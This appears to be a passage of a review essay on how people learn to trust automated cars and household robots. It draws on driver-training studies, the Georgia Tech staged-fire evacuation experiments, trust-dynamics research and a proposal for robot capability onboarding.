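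Experience may also increase confidence faster than knowledge. Carney and colleagues questioned buyers of cars with adaptive cruise control just after purchase and again six months later. The owners' confidence that they knew the system's limits had risen significantly, but the rise in their knowledge scores was only marginally significant.

### Does knowledge matter less with experience?

Among the 260 non-owners in DeGuzman's analysis of trust in cruise control, those who were better at identifying what the system could do trusted it less. Someone who was right 75% of the time in the comparison above would rate their trust about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale than someone who was guessing. Among the 94 owners, the relationship was not significant. DeGuzman concludes that knowledge of specific limits doesn't significantly influence trust once people have used a system, and takes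 this as a reason to teach drivers fewer limits.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. The estimated effect of knowledge was smaller for owners than for non-owners (−0.89 compared with −1.58), but a difference of that size would occur by chance about a third of the time. The estimated effect of optimism was slightly larger for owners (−0.29 compared with −0.23), and it was not significant for them mainly because there were fewer owners. Knowledge may affect owners' trust about as much as it affects non-owners' trust.

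In a follow-up survey of 193 people, DeGuzman asked how likely they would be to engage in activities such as texting or eating while driving, with and without each system. With both systems on, non-owners said they would be more likely to do so by 0.42 points out of 5, and owners by 0.34. People who trusted the systems more also reported being more willing, although this was only marginally significant for owners. Adding people's knowledge of the systems to a model that already included trust did not improve its predictions.

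So knowledge might still affect behaviour by changing trust. But the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and drivers may not admit, even to themselves, how often they look at their phones. To find out whether knowledge changes behaviour, a researcher would have to teach the limits to some owners but not others, and record how both groups drive their own cars over the following months.

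### Teaching the driver's job

DeGuzman's alternative is to teach drivers less about what the car can't do and more about what they have to do. This makes sense at Level 2, because the driver has to watch the road all the time and doesn't need to remember the car's limits to decide when to watch. The owner of a household robot does need to know its limits, because she will leave it alone for some jobs and watch it for others.

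To compare the two approaches, DeGuzman made two videos of about eight minutes each. Both introduced the systems and explained how their sensors worked. One then listed 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control might fail and 21 for lane keeping assist, so each situation got less than 12 seconds on average.

The other video showed only two situations, a slower car cutting in and a stretch of road with missing lane markings. Each appeared twice, first with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, then with the driver watching and taking over in time.

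Sixty-two people each watched one of the videos at home. They judged clips of real traffic before the video, after it, and again at least four weeks later. The videos differed little in their effects, but the significant differences DeGuzman found in the ratings and test scores pointed to drawbacks of the list of limits. Interviews suggested that the list could make people who had never used the systems less interested in trying them. That is a loss if the systems prevent crashes when used properly, though some reluctance might be reasonable after hearing 41 ways they can fail.

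DeGuzman then tested the approach with 47 people in a driving simulator (*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, 2024). Participants received one of the two kinds of training or none. The car monitored their attention, and they had another task to distract them. Eight times, the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and there were signs on the road beforehand that this might happen.

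Before any such signs appeared, people who had learned about their responsibility took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at the other task than people in either of the other groups. The car's attention monitor was already running, so this suggests that a few minutes of training can help even when the car has an alarm.

DeGuzman and colleagues found that drivers who had learned the list of limits took over from the car more slowly than both those who had learned about their responsibility and those who had no training. Learning the limits seems to have slowed people down, perhaps because they waited for a situation they recognised from the list or assumed that anything missing from it was safe. With only about 16 people in each group, the result may also be due to chance.

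Some benefits of the responsibility training, such as people looking more at the warning signs, appeared only in events that the training had covered. This suggests that the video, which included two well-chosen limits, taught people about particular situations as well as a general rule.

In May 2025, the AAA Foundation's *Effects of Training Content and Approach* noted that training can improve drivers' understanding, but that researchers still know little about which features make it effective. Participants in most of these experiments also had less at stake than drivers on public roads. Those who crashed in a simulator risked only lost points or embarrassment, and the obstacle on the test track was inflatable. People on real roads might be more careful, or they might grow careless after months without a problem.

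Householders would probably benefit less from responsibility training than drivers do. An owner who has to watch her robot all the time might as well do the job herself, so she needs to learn which jobs she can leave to it. The driving studies suggest telling her about a few limits at a time, with the reasons for them, shortly before she is likely to need them. For example, a good time to remind her that the robot's camera works poorly in the dark would be when it is about to carry a vase into a dim kitchen.

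## Does watching a robot work teach people more than being told about it?

An owner's experience has an advantage over a manual or a forecast because it concerns her robot in her kitchen. But when failures are rare, people learn about them slowly, as drivers' experience suggests, and they don't always act on what they have seen.

### The guide robot in the staged fire

Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech found an extreme case of this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A real robot, which an experimenter secretly steered by remote control, led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. It guided half of them well and half badly. When guiding badly, it moved in circles in a nearby room before reaching the right one (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, 2018).

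While the volunteer read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The volunteer came out and met the robot again. It pointed away from the route the volunteer had arrived by, and its directions conflicted with an emergency exit sign.

All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it lose its way. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to trust it, but not everyone (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

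The researchers then tried worse robots on 16 more people. They told some of them that the robot had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and even then most people didn't go back the way they had come. Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of the last 16 must have done so too. (Wagner and colleagues' totals differ by one person.)

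So neither watching the robot fail nor hearing that it was broken did much to stop people following it. With only 13 people in the group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of experience, though it makes a large one unlikely. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had guided them badly, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about 5% of the time.

### Were they trusting it?

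Afterwards, 81% of the volunteers said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred their trust from their own behavior. If so, the answers add little information beyond how many people followed it.

Most people who had seen the robot get lost remembered it, but some may have decided that it was irrelevant. A robot that can't find a meeting room might still be able to guide people to a fire exit, and with smoke in the hallway, people could assume that a robot pointing another way had information they lacked. If they reasoned this way and were wrong, they misjudged how well failure at one task predicts failure at another.

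Volunteers may also have followed the robot because they did not feel in danger. Several explained away the risk as part of the experiment, and others noticed the smoke but did not feel threatened by it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2022 paper from the same line of research, notes that a convincing sham emergency is hard to stage because people know they are in an experiment. But volunteers who found the emergency realistic also followed the robot, so disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Politeness and a wish to complete the study may also have contributed.

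According to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute where Robinette worked, the researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner and colleagues add that people in emergencies tend to become passive and accept instructions. Many volunteers never noticed the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot. The definition of trust that Wagner and colleagues use requires a person to recognise that she has an alternative. Volunteers who saw only one way out weren't trusting the robot in this sense, so "overtrust" would be the wrong word for what they did.

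If the volunteers followed the robot because they were hurried and saw no other option, their behaviour is weak evidence of how an owner would act at home. An owner deciding whether to leave a robot with a vase has time to think and knows that she can say no.

However, people also go along with robots when they are in no hurry. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Fifteen people recognised that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. These people didn't know they were in an experiment, and it would be odd to say they trusted the robot.

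*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from a home. Experience with a visibly faulty robot led people to rate it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they still carried out its irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests.

### Why did people refuse the same robot on a screen?

Before the staged fire, the same researchers had found that experience with a robot affected people's trust a great deal. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people had to get out of a virtual maze and could choose whether to use a guide robot. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) had already reported that a single failure in such a task caused a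 significant loss of trust.

Wagner and colleagues describe two versions of the maze. In one, people were told that they had to find the exit in time to survive. After the robot failed once, the number who chose to follow it fell by 50%, about as much as their stated trust. In the other, people could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly, and the number who followed the robot after a failure fell by only 30%, although people said they trusted it less. Some who distrusted it kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

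The researchers also built an on-screen version of the office, with the detour to the meeting room and the sudden emergency. Many people again stopped following a robot that had guided them badly, whereas people in the real building kept following it in nearly the same scenario.

Physical presence may account for some of the difference. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. The choice was also presented differently, since the robot on the screen asked people whether they wanted its guidance, while the one in the smoky hallway just pointed. People may use what they know about a robot mainly when something makes them stop and decide. If so, owners might draw more on their experience with a household robot if it asked "Will you stay or go?" before lifting a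 vase than if it just began.

### Has anyone repeated the fire?

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people who weren't expecting it. A robot offered to lead them to an exit that was farther away and less familiar, and 95.28% followed. (No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage. The figure fits 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left six people out of the count.)

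This confirms that people readily follow a guide robot in a staged alarm, but not the more surprising finding that they follow one they have just seen fail, because the main comparisons were between individuals and groups and between two robot designs. Wagner was also on both teams.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner wrote that he knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot from outside his own group. The robot in that study, by Boukas and colleagues, got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. This is far below 95%, but the experiments differ too much for it to count as a failed replication.

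### How trust changes from one attempt to the next

A volunteer in the staged fire had one experience with the robot and made one decision, but an owner sees her robot attempt chores week after week. Researchers therefore also need to know how people combine many successes and failures.

Wagner and colleagues describe a series of early experiments by Desai and colleagues in which people could interrupt a robot that was operating on its own. People trusted the robot less when it performed poorly. In their 2013 study, Desai and colleagues asked people at regular intervals whether their trust had changed, instead of waiting until the end.

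The timing of failures seems to matter as well as their frequency. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that a run of errors affects trust particularly when it comes near the end of an interaction. That fits with how people generally tend to give the latest outcome too much weight, although in other studies of how people revise their beliefs, they gave the earliest evidence the most weight.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked people's trust more closely, though it used a picture-recognition program rather than a robot. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then took a 40-question memory test. For each question, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the program's recommendation, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100. The program was right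 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

The program's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did, as earlier researchers had found with simulated process plants. A sensible person should also react more to the failures of a machine that usually succeeds, so this difference does not by itself show a bias against machines. By Laplace's rule of succession, an owner who has seen eight successes in ten attempts should expect a success rate of 75%. Another success should raise that to 77%, while a failure should lower it to 69%. The failure changes the estimate three times as much because it was a third as likely. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that trust fell by more than the rule predicts.

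When the program was wrong, people's trust in it fell further if their own final answer was also wrong. This is hard to justify, because the program had made the same kind of mistake whether or not the person corrected it. An owner who catches a vase that her robot drops learns as much about the robot's grip as one who sweeps up the pieces, but she will probably lose less trust in it. People who supervise carefully may therefore learn too little from the accidents they prevent.

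Trust also rose more when the program was right about a picture the person had got wrong, and fell slightly more when it was wrong about one the person had got right, though this second difference was only marginally significant. These reactions may have been reasonable, because failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of weakness than failing at a hard one, and a machine is more useful to people if it succeeds where they can't.

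### When do people change their minds?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when people would report their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), participants could change their trust rating whenever they liked, using a slider below the picture. Sixty-five people, mostly students, directed a simulated robot arm as it moved coloured blocks onto a rack in a space station.

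The arm ran one of two programs, and the screen showed which. "Gamma" always put the block in the right place, and "Echo" put it in the wrong place half the time. Each person watched ten rounds of four blocks, with a program chosen at random for each round.

The timing of people's slider ratings depended mainly on how far the arm had got with its task, and little on whether it succeeded or how much they trusted it. Afterwards, people said they had based their trust on the robot's performance or on the outcome. They seem to have waited to see where the block ended up. An owner who has left the house can also judge by outcomes, but she sees only the last one, so if the vase is on the shelf when she gets home, she won't know whether it nearly fell on the way.

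The labels made learning easier than it would be at home. Dekarske and colleagues had found in earlier work that a name and a colour were enough for people to keep consistent opinions of different programs. A household robot that is excellent with cups but poor with vases has the same name and arm for both, so those cues wouldn't help its owner tell the two abilities apart.

### Do people learn as fast as they should?

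*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's learning with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system, again not a robot, that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to fix its accuracy at each task. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the system's output or acted on their own.

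People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. By the same arithmetic as before, an owner who expects a 50% success rate and then sees ten successes in a row should raise her estimate to about 92%. If she moved only half as far, she would expect 71%. With a €10 bowl at risk and watching still costing €2, she should leave the robot alone if she expects a success rate above 80%. At 71% she would keep watching, even though the evidence justified leaving it alone.

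Some of this slowness may be reasonable, because how fast a person should revise a belief depends on how firmly she held it at first. Ten trials should change a newcomer's mind more than that of someone with years of experience with such systems. The result also seems to conflict with research on "algorithm aversion", cited by Biswas and colleagues, in which seeing a few errors lowered people's trust by more than Bayes' rule would allow. People might revise a percentage slowly but still react strongly against errors, though this is hard to tell because the two lines of research use different measures.

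People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who rated the system's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because they think a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict for a robot. The same gripper picks up cups and vases, so success with one is some evidence about the other. How much to carry over depends on how similar the tasks are, which is hard for owners to judge. For half the chores in the household-task study, the record on a similar task was misleading.

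What people believed about the system's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output, so in this experiment what people learned did affect what they did. (The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, confident people relied on the system less even when their beliefs about it were the same, but according to its introduction, confidence did not predict reliance once beliefs were taken into account.) Unlike the people in the staged fire, participants here sat at a screen, faced an explicit choice each time and had nothing to fear.

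### Ten good days

Even a perfect learner would learn slowly from watching a good robot, because it rarely fails. If a robot fails 5% of the time, about 60% of new owners would see no failure in their first ten attempts (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

| Robot's failure rate | Chance of no failures in ten attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Average loss per attempt if left alone with a €40 vase |
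|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 | €0.40 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | €2 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | €4 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 | €8 |

If watching costs €2, an owner does equally well whether she watches the robot that fails 5% of the time or leaves it alone with the vase, but she should watch the one that fails 10% of the time. Yet more than a third of people who own the less reliable robot would see no failures in ten attempts. If an owner starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either robot, ten attempts without a failure should make her only 63% sure that she has the better one.

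Chance also gives owners of identical robots different evidence. If each robot fails 5% of the time, about 32% of owners would see exactly one failure in ten attempts and about 9% would see more. Owners would therefore have good reason to disagree about how reliable the robot is.

An owner learns a robot's overall success rate better by being told it than by watching. A manufacturer can test the robot a thousand times and report the result in one sentence, while an owner who sees one attempt a day would need nearly three years to see as many. Watching is better for learning what the average leaves out, such as whether her shelf is too high for the arm or how the robot behaves just before it drops something.

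### Meeting the limits first

Pagliarani and colleagues propose speeding up this learning through "capability onboarding", structured first sessions in which new users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. They point out that drivers of partly automated cars currently discover what the car can't do by watching it fail.

If a robot's failures cluster in certain tasks, watching it do those tasks can teach an owner more than watching its ordinary work. Suppose a robot fails half the time with wet glasses and never with anything else, and one job in ten involves a wet glass. Its overall failure rate is 5%, so an owner who watches ten ordinary jobs will probably see no failures. If she instead watched it pick up five wet glasses in a first session, she would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. She would also learn which objects to keep away from it, which she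 couldn't learn from the 5% figure alone.

The sessions could also mislead her. An owner who has watched a robot drop half of what it picked up may decide that it is hopeless, and if people carry beliefs from one task to another, she may stop trusting it with dry plates too. Somebody would have to explain that the cases were chosen because they were hard, and show her some easy ones. The glasses would presumably be cheap or unbreakable, and if people lose less trust when a mistake does no harm, a safe rehearsal might leave a weaker impression than one real accident.

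A session can include only the limits the manufacturer knows about and is willing to show. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that home robots are now sold with expressive faces, soft surfaces and carefully chosen videos. They cite a study in which one short encounter with a soft gripper significantly raised people's trust in robots. A company could easily turn a first session into a more persuasive version of the video.

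Pagliarani and colleagues recommend onboarding but report no test of it. The demonstration drive in the car studies didn't clearly teach people the system's limits, but it wasn't designed around failures, so it is weak evidence of what a session with five wet glasses would teach people.

The lesson would also go out of date. A software update might enable the robot to handle wet glasses while its owner kept drying them by hand. Another robot's gripper pads might wear smooth over a year in which nothing broke, while its owner grew more confident every month. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the second case, overtrust after many uneventful handovers, more important, and a study that lasts one session can't detect it.
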